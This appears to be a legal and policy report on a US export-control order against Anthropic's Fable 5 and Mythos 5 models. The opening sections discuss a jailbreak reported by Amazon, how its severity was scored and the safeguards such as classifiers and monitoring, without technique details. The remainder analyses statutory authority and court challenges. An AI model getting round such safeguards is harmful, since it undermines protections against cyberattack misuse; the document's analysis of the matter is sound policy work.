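| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | Fairly low, because Moussouris says the researchers did several steps by hand | Officials have given no details |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique | Low while Amazon kept it private, but higher once Moussouris described it publicly | High, if a China-linked group was already using it |

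A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated level 0, however easy or well known the technique is. On Anthropic's account, the finding was therefore merely informational. Sacks's account would probably put it near the top of the scale, but officials have published too little for anyone to calculate a level.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

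The scale thus takes an incremental approach to risk, counting only what a model adds to an attacker's existing tools. This is sensible for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but the scale comes from one party to the dispute and makes that party's main defence decisive. Officials seem to have reasoned differently. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they fell below the bar that Mythos had set. For a model above that bar, a successful bypass is worrying even when its first results are trivial, because it shows that the safeguards on the model's dangerous abilities can fail.

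Anthropic replies that it never relied on one safeguard. It also trains the model to refuse, monitors use and keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. On the public evidence, its assessment of this jailbreak is more convincing than the government's. Anthropic named the models it tested, and two experts who read the report broadly agreed with the company, while officials have published nothing that outsiders could check. The NSA may hold better evidence, but no one can give it much weight until the government at least outlines what the agency found.

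### What would reasonable handling have been?

A developer that receives a report like Amazon's should first find out how serious it is. Anthropic did this quickly. By the evening of 12 June it had reviewed the report and checked the results against other models, including GPT-5.5.

Anthropic does not seem to have been slow to fix the flaw. Kahn notes that it is unclear when Amazon first contacted the company, but Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the order came. The new classifier was ready within 18 days of the order. Nobody has said how long it took to build, but the 90 minutes Anthropic says it had were probably not enough to train a filter and check what else it blocks.

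Sacks accuses Anthropic of refusing both to withdraw the model and to fix the flaw. The first claim is well supported, since officials say they asked for a withdrawal and Fable 5 stayed online until after the letter arrived. The second is less clear. Anthropic told officials that the technique did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, which they could reasonably have heard as a refusal. The company also says that it received no technical details and that nobody genuinely asked it to cooperate, according to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank. The complaint about details is not very persuasive, because Anthropic already had what it believed was the relevant report.

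Anthropic had an option between leaving Fable 5 as it was and shutting it down. It could have widened the safety margin for a few days, or sent all requests involving security flaws to Opus 4.8, while it and the NSA tested how far the technique went. It already had the systems to do this. It had also shown that it could respond quickly when, the day after launch, it answered user complaints by announcing a change in how Fable 5 handled requests for help with training AI models. A temporary limit would have annoyed programmers, but much less than losing the model for over two weeks. According to reported accounts of Friday's calls, officials demanded a fix or a withdrawal, and Anthropic argued that neither was necessary.

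Neither Anthropic nor the officials were candid enough. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports an official's complaint that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could occur. The company had said so publicly when it released Fable 5, so it can hardly have been hiding the fact. But it might have done more to explain to officials beforehand which jailbreaks it expected, which would alarm it and how it would respond. Amodei had said in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death", so officials who remembered that had some reason to be startled when he called this one narrow. The officials should have told Anthropic clearly what they thought the technique could unlock and what test would change their minds.

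Anthropic has since promised to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Waiting for confirmation seems late, since a temporary limit is most useful before an attack, while the severity is still in doubt. Anthropic was probably right on 12 June that Amazon's finding was minor, but it does not seem to have offered officials any protection in case it was wrong.

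## Did the Commerce Department have the legal authority?

According to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq (2026), the June 12 letter rested on a section of ECRA on emerging technology, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), and a BIS rule on military intelligence, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b). Each lets the Commerce Department require a licence by writing to a single company, but only for an export, a reexport (from one foreign country to another) or a transfer within a foreign country. The letter's legal basis therefore also depended on whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

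Commerce had a good claim to control the models' weights. Its claim was much weaker over ordinary customers, who typed questions and read answers, and weakest over customers inside the United States.

### Emerging technology under ECRA

Section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code has two stages. Under subsection (a), the President must run a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security". Under subsection (b)(1), the Commerce Secretary then sets controls on "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The Secretary may publish regulations or use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

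The statute therefore clearly allows is-informed letters, but on a plain reading it allows them only for technology that the agencies have already identified. Before identifying a technology, the agencies must consider its development abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. They must also give the public a chance to comment. Congress seems to have required comment here deliberately, since it generally exempted export controls from the usual comment procedure.

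Neither the Harvard Law Review nor Mondaq reports that the letter pointed to any such identification. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler's claim that other agencies had not needed to review the order is hard to reconcile with § 4817. The section requires a joint process for identifying technologies, and it allows the Secretary to set the level of control, including a licence requirement, "in coordination with" the Defense and State secretaries and others "as appropriate". The phrase "as appropriate" gives Kessler some room to argue his claim, but it doesn't remove the need for an identification.

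Commerce could reply that interim controls are most useful before the slow process of identifying a technology has finished, since a new hacking ability might spread around the world while agencies were still reading comments. This is a sensible argument about what the law should be, but the statute lists interim controls among the ways to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", so they more naturally cover the period between identifying a technology and publishing a regulation. Commerce could also rely on an earlier identification broad enough to include AI models, if there is one.

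The section's history also suggests that Congress was thinking about technologies rather than companies. According to Akin Gump, an earlier proposal would have had the committee that reviews foreign investment also examine some American investments abroad. But a company could still have sent the same technology overseas through an ordinary sale. Congress instead required more effort within the export control system to identify the technologies themselves. Section 4817 also requires the State Department to propose that allied governments control each identified technology. A letter to one developer fits awkwardly with this approach, unless no other developer has a comparable product, as officials believed was the case with Mythos.

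Relying on § 4817 also subjected Commerce to a restriction that commentators on the letter have largely overlooked. The Berman Amendment, part of the law on economic sanctions, stops the government from using that law to restrict "informational materials". § 4817 forbids the Secretary to use the section's powers on technology described in the sanctions law's exemptions, and the Berman Amendment is one of those exemptions. The Harvard Law Review describes the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack, which is true of the EAR in general but not of controls imposed under § 4817. Legion, the Anthropic customer that sued over the order, argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials. Legion might well have lost on this point, because the amendment has its own exceptions, but Commerce could not dismiss the argument on the ground that the amendment belongs to a different statute.

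### The military-intelligence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its controls on military-intelligence uses in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), as part of implementing the Export Control Reform Act. Under § 744.22(a), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that an item is for a military-intelligence use or user connected with Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, or any country in two heavily restricted groups that include Iran and North Korea.

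Under paragraph (b), which the June 12 letter cited, BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR because there is an "unacceptable risk" of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in those countries. BIS may do this regardless of what the exporter knows.

The rule defines a military-intelligence user narrowly, as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Other government intelligence agencies come under a different section, and an ordinary criminal gang is not a military-intelligence user. Much of what the public fears from Fable 5, including AI-assisted attacks on banks, therefore falls outside this rule unless military intelligence is behind it.

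The best argument for extending this short list of countries to a worldwide order rests on the word "diversion". A GRU officer who wanted to use Fable 5 might go through a front company in Portugal or buy an account from a student in Brazil. The rule covers Russian military intelligence "wherever located", and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality. Officials could therefore argue that access from any country carried a risk of diversion. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept in Mondaq that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk.

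This argument is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Anyone could sign up for Fable, but Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos, so officials could have assessed them one by one. The government reportedly suspected one of these organisations of links to China, but that would have justified a letter about only that organisation.

The argument is too broad because it applies to almost anything sold online. If "specific exports" can mean every export to every foreign person, the rule's list of countries has no effect. Mondaq says no previous licence requirement on these grounds has covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

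The rest of § 744.22 is also better suited to a suspicious shipment than to a company's whole customer base. BIS reviews applications under the section with a presumption of denial, and applicants must include everything they know about the military-intelligence use or user. To serve a hospital in Canada, Anthropic would have had to apply under that presumption, even though there was no military connection to describe.

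The rule's text does not limit how many exports one letter can cover, so a judge reluctant to second-guess national security officials might accept a broad one. But the rule more readily supports a letter about risky routes to the model, such as anonymous accounts, resellers or customers with unclear ownership.

### A prompt from Paris

The most familiar kind of export is sending or taking an item out of the country, and the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter used this language. But when a French translator in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights, architecture and source code stay on a server in the United States, and only the text of the answer reaches her.

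If Anthropic had sent her a working copy of the model, that would have been an export, even if she could not read its code. Export controls have long applied to intangible things such as encryption software. Hosted access is a harder case because the customer never receives the thing the government wants to control. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

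In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Mondaq reports that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website after the June 12 letter. BIS wrote them before anyone offered a model like Fable, and an agency can change its interpretation of its own rules. But a company that had built its business on the old interpretation could reasonably expect BIS to announce the change and explain it.

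The answer would be different if Anthropic or one of its cloud partners ran the model in a data centre in Ireland. They would then have sent a copy of the weights out of the country, which looks like an ordinary export. Commerce could plausibly have used the letter to control where companies keep copies of the model, but that would not have stopped the translator from using a copy in Virginia.

Commerce also had to fit the model into a legal category. Under ECRA, technology must be necessary for making or using some item, but Mayer Brown's lawyers point out in Mondaq that the letter does not identify one. They believe this was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology does include "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, so the word is very unlikely to have been meant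 to cover chatbots.

This problem of categories matters more for Section 4817 than for § 744.22, the letter's other provision. Section 4817 lets Commerce control only technology, whereas § 744.22 applies to "any item subject to the EAR", which includes software. Commerce could therefore call the model software and rely on § 744.22 alone, but it would still have to show that the software had been exported.

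### A prompt from Ohio

If the user is an Indian graduate student in Columbus, Ohio, on a student visa, her question and the answer both stay in the United States. Commerce then has authority over the exchange only through the deemed export rule, which covers only releases of technology or source code.

Commerce would first have to show that a release took place. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a person who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received its technology. Theoretical or potential access is not a release either, because it reveals nothing. The Harvard Law Review applies this to Fable and calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of prompts and answers as a release of the model's technology. The student sees no weights, architecture or source code.

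Comparing her to someone running a program would not help Commerce, because the deemed export rule does not cover object code. If Anthropic could give her a conventional program in object code without making a deemed export, it is hard to see why letting her send requests to a program on Anthropic's server should count as one.

Even if her use of Fable were a release, the law would treat it as an export to India, which is not among the countries in § 744.22. Commerce would then have to argue that a prompt typed in Ohio, but treated as an export to India, created an unacceptable risk of diversion to an entity such as Chinese military intelligence. That might be true of a particular student, but it is not believable of foreign students in general. The Harvard Law Review concludes that if hosted access is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals inside the United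 States.

Giving an Indian engineer at Anthropic direct access to the weights for her work, however, probably is a release. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control law. He also warns that controlling them might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

Commerce soon gave up part of this stronger claim. Its letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, "including deemed exports and reexports", as Reddie quotes it. That wording indicates that Commerce still regarded at least some access to the model as a deemed export, two weeks after lawyers began to question the idea.

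### Had Anthropic already published Fable?

The Export Administration Regulations do not apply to published software. The Harvard Law Review described this exclusion as "a plausible out" for Anthropic because it protects widely disseminated software. Anthropic had opened Fable 5 to the public three days before the order. Mythos 5 could not qualify in the same way because only selected organisations had it.

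Commerce could object that Anthropic had not published Fable in any ordinary sense, because customers could use it but could not download it, copy it or pass it on. This seems right, but the same reasoning implies that the translator in Paris did not receive the software when she used Fable. Commerce would have to explain why hosted access transfers the model for the purposes of the export rule but not the publication rule.

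### Commerce's best replies

Commerce's first good reply is that hosted access gradually releases the model, because users can copy its abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted its models' abilities this way.

The Harvard Law Review responds with another comparison to object code, from which a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code, though doing so is difficult and inefficient. The EAR still exclude object code from the deemed export rule, so the possibility of extracting something valuable doesn't by itself turn access into a release.

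This comparison settles the Ohio case better than the Paris one, because sending object code abroad is still an export. But distillation is a weak reason to cut off even the translator in Paris, because a person who asks a few questions a day is not copying the model. The danger comes from accounts that send questions in bulk, often in coordination, and a letter meant to prevent distillation would have targeted those accounts.

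Commerce's second reply is stronger because it does not depend on whether the model itself has moved. Rozenshtein suggests that some of the model's answers might be controlled technology, because they could help someone develop or use cyberattack tools that the EAR already cover. If Fable gave the translator in Paris the design of such a tool, controlled information would have left the country. If it gave the same answer to the student in Ohio, it would have revealed that information to a foreign person. Commerce would not have to stretch the meaning of "export" or "release" in either case.

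The main difficulty is that the letter did not take this approach. The Harvard Law Review notes that it imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves, without mentioning individual answers or any controlled items they might help someone build. The dangerous answers also did not exist when the order arrived, so Commerce was arguably restricting potential access to information, which BIS has said is not a release.

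Commerce would have to argue that the risk of a few dangerous answers made a ban on all foreign use a necessary precaution. Rozenshtein thinks that argument would depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked. If they reliably stopped the dangerous answers, there would be little left to control. If anyone could get around them, Commerce could say that it had no narrower way to keep controlled technology from foreign users. The dispute over Amazon's jailbreak would then matter legally as well as technically. On the public evidence, Commerce would struggle to make its case, because Anthropic found that less capable models could produce the same results.

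The government might also point to the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, which already restrict some cloud-based services and so suggest that an American law can treat a service as something a company sends abroad. But those sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers a wide range of transactions with foreigners, while the EAR rest on ECRA and its narrower idea of an export. The Harvard Law Review finds that the emergency law would have been an "even shakier" basis for acting against Anthropic. The Berman Amendment applies directly to that law, and the Treasury has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter.

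### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

On 12 January 2026, five months before the letter, the U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would give Commerce much of the power that the letter presupposed it already had. The vote was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*.

The bill would add "remote access" to ECRA as a category alongside exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The category would cover a foreign person who uses a controlled item from a different location through the internet or a cloud service. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

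In the House debate on the bill (Congressional Record, 2026), its sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items" and called this a major loophole. Bill Huizenga described the bill's purpose as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." The members were thinking mostly of Chinese companies renting advanced chips in overseas data centres, but Michael Baumgartner also mentioned access to tools for offensive cyber operations, which is close to what officials later feared from Mythos.

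Mayer Brown's lawyers and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that export law did not already cover remote use. The bill is evidence of how lawmakers and the industry understood the law, but it does not prove what the law means. A different Congress passed ECRA in 2018, only one chamber has passed this bill, and legislators sometimes write a power into law to end an argument about whether it exists. Gabe Amo, who spoke for the Democrats, told the House only that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, which leaves open whether it does so implicitly.

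If the bill had been law in June, it would have helped Commerce a great deal. The translator in Paris would clearly have been using the model remotely. The student in Ohio apparently would have been too, because the definition depends on whether she and the server are in different places, not different countries. Baumgartner told the House that the bill was about people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text the House passed does not list any countries. Commerce would still have had to show that the model was an item under its jurisdiction, and the Secretary would have had to make a finding about the risk. When Commerce issues new regulations, the bill would also require it to keep congressional committees informed about the risk, how the rules would address it and their effect on the economy. The bill does not expressly require this for letters to individual companies.

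The bill has not become law. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it in the Senate Banking Committee in August. In late November, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) still described it as passed only by the House.

Congress may address part of the subject through legislation. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three other export control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. As Eastland describes them, these provisions concern chips, so they would not settle whether a foreigner's use of an American model is an export.

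### The listing for model weights

Commerce once had a published control on model weights. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, its Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly restricted exports of advanced chips. The rule also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, for the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights.

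The entry never had any practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, BIS said it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS promised a replacement "in the future", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), but the replacement took 18 months.

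4E091 was still in the EAR, though unenforced, when Lutnick signed the letter. BIS had announced that it was rescinding the rule but did not amend the regulations until November 2026. Some accounts of the Anthropic order treat the listing as already gone by June 2026. According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce was unlikely to use a listing because BIS had rescinded the rule in May 2025, and Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office.

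Commerce might therefore have tried to revive its own listing. That would have been embarrassing, because the administration had said the Diffusion Rule stifled American innovation. It also would not have achieved what officials wanted. The listing could have restricted sending weights abroad or giving them to foreign engineers, but it would not have covered people who only typed prompts.

Mondaq suggests that BIS could instead use category 0Y521, a temporary place on the control list for items it has not yet classified. BIS would publish the technical features that make a model worrying, so every developer would know whether its products were covered. This would answer the complaint that the letter singled out one company, but BIS would still need some basis for treating hosted access as an export.

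The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and noted that it had never enforced the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed 4E091 and a companion provision that had extended the control to some items made abroad.

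Neither BIS's summary nor Holland & Knight's account describes a new control on models to replace it. The new licence requirements cover advanced chips and related equipment, software and technology. For example, an exporter needs a licence to send chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

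The rule affects models only indirectly. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also intends the rule to cover a data centre that rents computing power to a customer who trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A cloud business could therefore find it harder to get chips because one of its customers sells AI services in China. But the licence is for the chips, and the developer doesn't need one to let someone use its model.

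This rule approaches remote access more cautiously than the June 12 letter did. It controls physical chips that companies send to foreign countries or already keep there, and sets conditions on how data centres use them, so BIS did not have to claim that renting out computing power is itself an export. This suggests that the agency prefers a more secure legal basis when it has time to write a rule, though it does not prove that BIS doubts the theory behind the letter. Neither account mentions any change to § 744.22, so Commerce could presumably send another developer a similar letter.

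### Is a developer's attitude to safety a lawful ground?

Neither provision Lutnick cited mentions a developer's attitude to safety. When Commerce sets the level of control under § 4817, it must consider which countries face restrictions, who might use the technology and what they might do with it. Section 744.22 addresses the risk that military intelligence will get an item. Even under the Remote Access Security Act, the test would be whether the use of an item is dangerous, not whether its supplier is responsible.

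A developer's conduct can still be evidence, but only of a risk that these provisions cover. For example, a company's refusal to find out who its customers are makes it easier for a military intelligence agency to become one of them. A company's rudeness to officials, or its belief that they are exaggerating, does not make diversion more likely.

Under § 744.22(b), BIS may require a licence "because" of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use or diversion. The letter relied on military-intelligence grounds, but David Sacks explained the order by saying that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw its product. If officials acted because Anthropic would not cooperate, they did not have the reason that the rule requires.

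The government's best answer is that both explanations can be true. Officials may have believed that Fable 5 could help Chinese or Russian military intelligence, and hoped to deal with the danger by agreement. The danger would then have given them the legal power to act, and Anthropic's refusal would explain why they used it on 12 June. That is ordinary behaviour for a regulator, but the answer works only if officials had concluded that there was such a danger, and the letter contained no facts to show that they had. Because ECRA limits court review, they may never have to produce such facts.

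When Commerce lifted the controls, it reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. Neither § 4817 nor § 744.22 makes breaking such commitments a ground for requiring a licence. To reimpose the requirement lawfully under § 744.22, Commerce would have to find that the breach had created an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use or diversion.

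## Could the company or its customers challenge such an order in court?

A company or customer that thinks Commerce broke the law can sue, but it has fewer arguments than in most disputes with a federal agency, and the order may end before a judge can rule. Anthropic negotiated over the June 12 letter instead of suing. One of its customers sued but dropped the case within about two weeks, without a ruling on whether the letter was lawful.

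### What ECRA takes away

People who challenge a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make decisions. It lets a judge set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because the agency ignored important evidence or gave no adequate reason. The June 12 letter would have been vulnerable to such a claim because it contained no facts to support its conclusion about military intelligence.

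ECRA blocks the claim because section 4821 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts most functions under the Act from the APA's provisions on judicial review, rulemaking and hearings. The 1979 export law also exempted Commerce from the APA's judicial review provisions, and according to the National Academies Press it was the only major export control statute that did.

Civil penalties are an exception, because Commerce must offer a formal hearing before imposing them. A developer that defied an is-informed letter could therefore get a fuller hearing than one that obeyed it, but few would take that risk, because a wilful violation can lead to prison.

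Even where a court can hear a case, judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, and they may have to rely on evidence that the company cannot see. For example, the government could show a judge the NSA's findings on Fable 5 in private, and Anthropic's lawyers would have to rebut them without knowing what they were. Moloney (2025) similarly criticizes Entity List decisions, which often lack transparency and face limited judicial review, and proposes that officials give each listed party a factual justification and cite the part of ECRA they rely on.

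### The claim that Commerce exceeded its powers

Section 4821 does not stop courts from asking whether Commerce had the power to act at all. A claim that it lacked that power is called an ultra vires ("beyond the powers") claim. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment explains that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, uses such claims to hold the Postal Service to its statutes, even though Congress has also exempted the Postal Service from the APA.

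The challenger generally has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a clear and specific command from Congress, not just that it made a mistake. Midpage's case brief *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022) lists precedents that limit relief to "extreme agency error" and "blatant lawlessness".

Two companies failed to meet this standard in the D.C. Circuit in July 2022. FedEx argued that Commerce could not hold it liable for aiding an export violation it did not know about. The court found that the statute's text, earlier cases and deference on national security all supported Commerce, according to Justia's *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022). The other company, Changji Esquel, ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang. Commerce had put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, which the company denied. It sought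 an immediate injunction against the listing, arguing that Commerce had acted ultra vires, but the D.C. Circuit (2022) upheld the trial judge's refusal to grant one.

Anthropic's best ultra vires argument would be that § 4817 allows controls only on technology the agencies have already identified, because that limit is fairly definite. The argument that hosted access is not an export may be right, but it suits an ultra vires claim less well, because a judge could think Commerce had misread "export" without finding the error blatant.

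Commerce would also need only one valid basis for the order. If a court rejected § 4817 as a basis, Commerce could rely on the military-intelligence rule or on ECRA's general grant of power to take any action necessary to carry out the Act, which Midpage's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd* notes.

The law has since become somewhat more favorable to challengers. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation. But the Court based that decision on the APA's judicial review provisions, and ECRA exempts Commerce from them. The decision may therefore help Anthropic less than it would help a company challenging an ordinary regulation.

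A challenger could also invoke the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. An article in War on the Rocks considers the consequences of extending the doctrine to AI. A power to switch off frontier models seems like a good candidate for the doctrine. The government would answer that Congress deliberately gave the Commerce Department broad authority over exports, and that a letter about two products is much narrower than a national licensing system.

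### The claim that the order restrained speech

American courts presume that a "prior restraint", such as a rule requiring permission before someone speaks or publishes, is unconstitutional. When they allow licences for speech, they generally require clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and the government to justify each refusal. The export system meets these requirements poorly. Applications under the military-intelligence rule face a presumption of denial, which puts the burden on the applicant, and ECRA allows little judicial review.

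All this helps only if the order restricted speech. In *Bernstein* and *Junger*, cases that began in the 1990s, federal appeals courts treated encryption source code as speech, partly because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Nobody reads a model's weights that way, so Anthropic would do better to rely on the model's answers, which reflect the company's choices about how the model should respond. A customer could claim a right to receive those answers, since the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign publications. Courts have not yet settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers.

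The government would argue that it was regulating what Fable 5 can do, regardless of the ideas its answers express. Courts apply a more lenient test to such rules than to rules aimed at ideas. In January 2025, the Supreme Court used that test to uphold a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, and gave considerable weight to the government's national security reasons. The government could add that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights and that the letter never barred Americans from using Fable 5.

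The last point is weak, because officials could easily have foreseen that Anthropic would have to shut everyone out. Even the lenient test does not let the government restrict substantially more speech than it needs to, and the letter covered harmless uses, such as a French user asking for recipes, as well as dangerous ones, such as a Russian officer writing malware. The TikTok law, unlike this order, also came from Congress after long debate. A speech claim would therefore be stronger against the order's breadth than against the licence requirement alone.

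### The claim that Anthropic had no chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away liberty or property without "due process of law", which usually means notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic would have to show that it lost something the Constitution protects, such as its rights under customer contracts, and that the procedure was inadequate. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes to withdraw the models and received only verbal evidence of a threat.

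A useful precedent is *Ralls*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2014. President Obama had ordered a company owned by Chinese nationals to sell wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The court held that the government should have let the company see and rebut the unclassified evidence against it, even though the case concerned national security.

The government would argue that nobody has a constitutional right to export and that it can act first in an emergency and hear objections later. It could also point out that officials talked to Anthropic for hours on 12 June, and that the company could have applied for a licence. BIS's rules generally let anyone directly harmed by its decisions appeal to the head of BIS, though in this case he would have been reconsidering a letter signed by his own boss.

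FedEx made a due process claim too, and lost. According to International Trade Insights' *D.C. Federal Judge Rules EAR Does Not Infringe FedEx's Rights* (2020), Judge John Bates reasoned that common carriers are "repeat players" with the knowledge and scale to follow the export rules. A judge might see Anthropic the same way, but FedEx objected to published rules it could study in advance, while Anthropic learned of its new duty the day it took effect.

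This seems the most promising of the constitutional claims, though winning it might not have achieved much. A court could have ordered Commerce to explain its decision and hear the company's reply, but Commerce could then have imposed the same controls again.

Customers would have a harder time challenging the order than the company would. In 1980, the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government cut off the home's public funding, because their loss was only an indirect result. The government would make the same argument about customers who lost access to Fable 5.

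### Legion's lawsuit

The customer that sued, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It filed *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal trial court in Washington on 23 June, naming Lutnick among the defendants. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried that officials could later treat another developer, such as OpenAI, the same way, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

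Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The exemption in § 4821 was an obvious obstacle to the APA claim. Legion might have replied that the exemption covers only functions "under" ECRA, which would exclude an order that ECRA does not authorise. But Legion would first have to prove that Commerce exceeded its powers, which brings the case back to the ultra vires claim.

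CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order while the case continued. To get one, Legion would have had to show that it was likely to win and that waiting would cause harm a court could not repair later. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company cannot win back the competitive ground it loses while a model is unavailable. "Existential" seems too strong, since Opus 4.8 was still available, though Legion said that Fable 5 had been central to its development work.

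A court would first have asked whether Legion had "standing", meaning a personal stake in the dispute. A plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably fix.

Legion was well placed to meet these conditions. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, and it had lost that use. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) points out that Legion's developers included Canadians working in Canada, whom the order itself barred from using the model. That would have weakened any government argument that Anthropic caused the loss by shutting out everyone, including Americans. A ruling for Legion would probably also have restored its access, because Anthropic had promised to do so as soon as it could.

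Commerce ended the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so it was not a neutral observer when it criticized the terms of 30 June.

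### Could the case have continued?

Federal courts decide only live disputes. Once Fable 5 was available again, a judge had no order left to suspend or set aside, and the government could have argued that the case was "moot". Claims for damages can keep a case going after the harm has stopped, but the reported requests were only for relief from the order, and the government is generally immune from such claims unless Congress has allowed them.

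Courts can still decide a moot case if the dispute is "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged action must be too short for a court to decide the case in time, and the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face it again. The controls lasted 18 days. The government normally has 60 days just to answer a complaint, and FedEx's case took about three years from filing to the appeal ruling. Commerce could reply that its order had no end date and was brief only because the negotiations succeeded.

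Legion would have found it harder to show that the same thing was likely to happen to it again. Rothrock's fear that OpenAI might be next would count only if Legion also depended on OpenAI's models. Legion could have pointed out that Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose the controls on Anthropic, but reimposing them would require a broken commitment or a change in circumstances, neither of which Legion controlled.

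A related rule would have helped Legion more. A defendant that voluntarily stops the challenged conduct must show that it is not reasonably likely to resume before a court will dismiss the case as moot. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took a man off the No Fly List and said it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that his case was not moot, because the promise did not rule out listing him again for similar conduct. Commerce gave even less assurance, since its letter warned that the controls might return.

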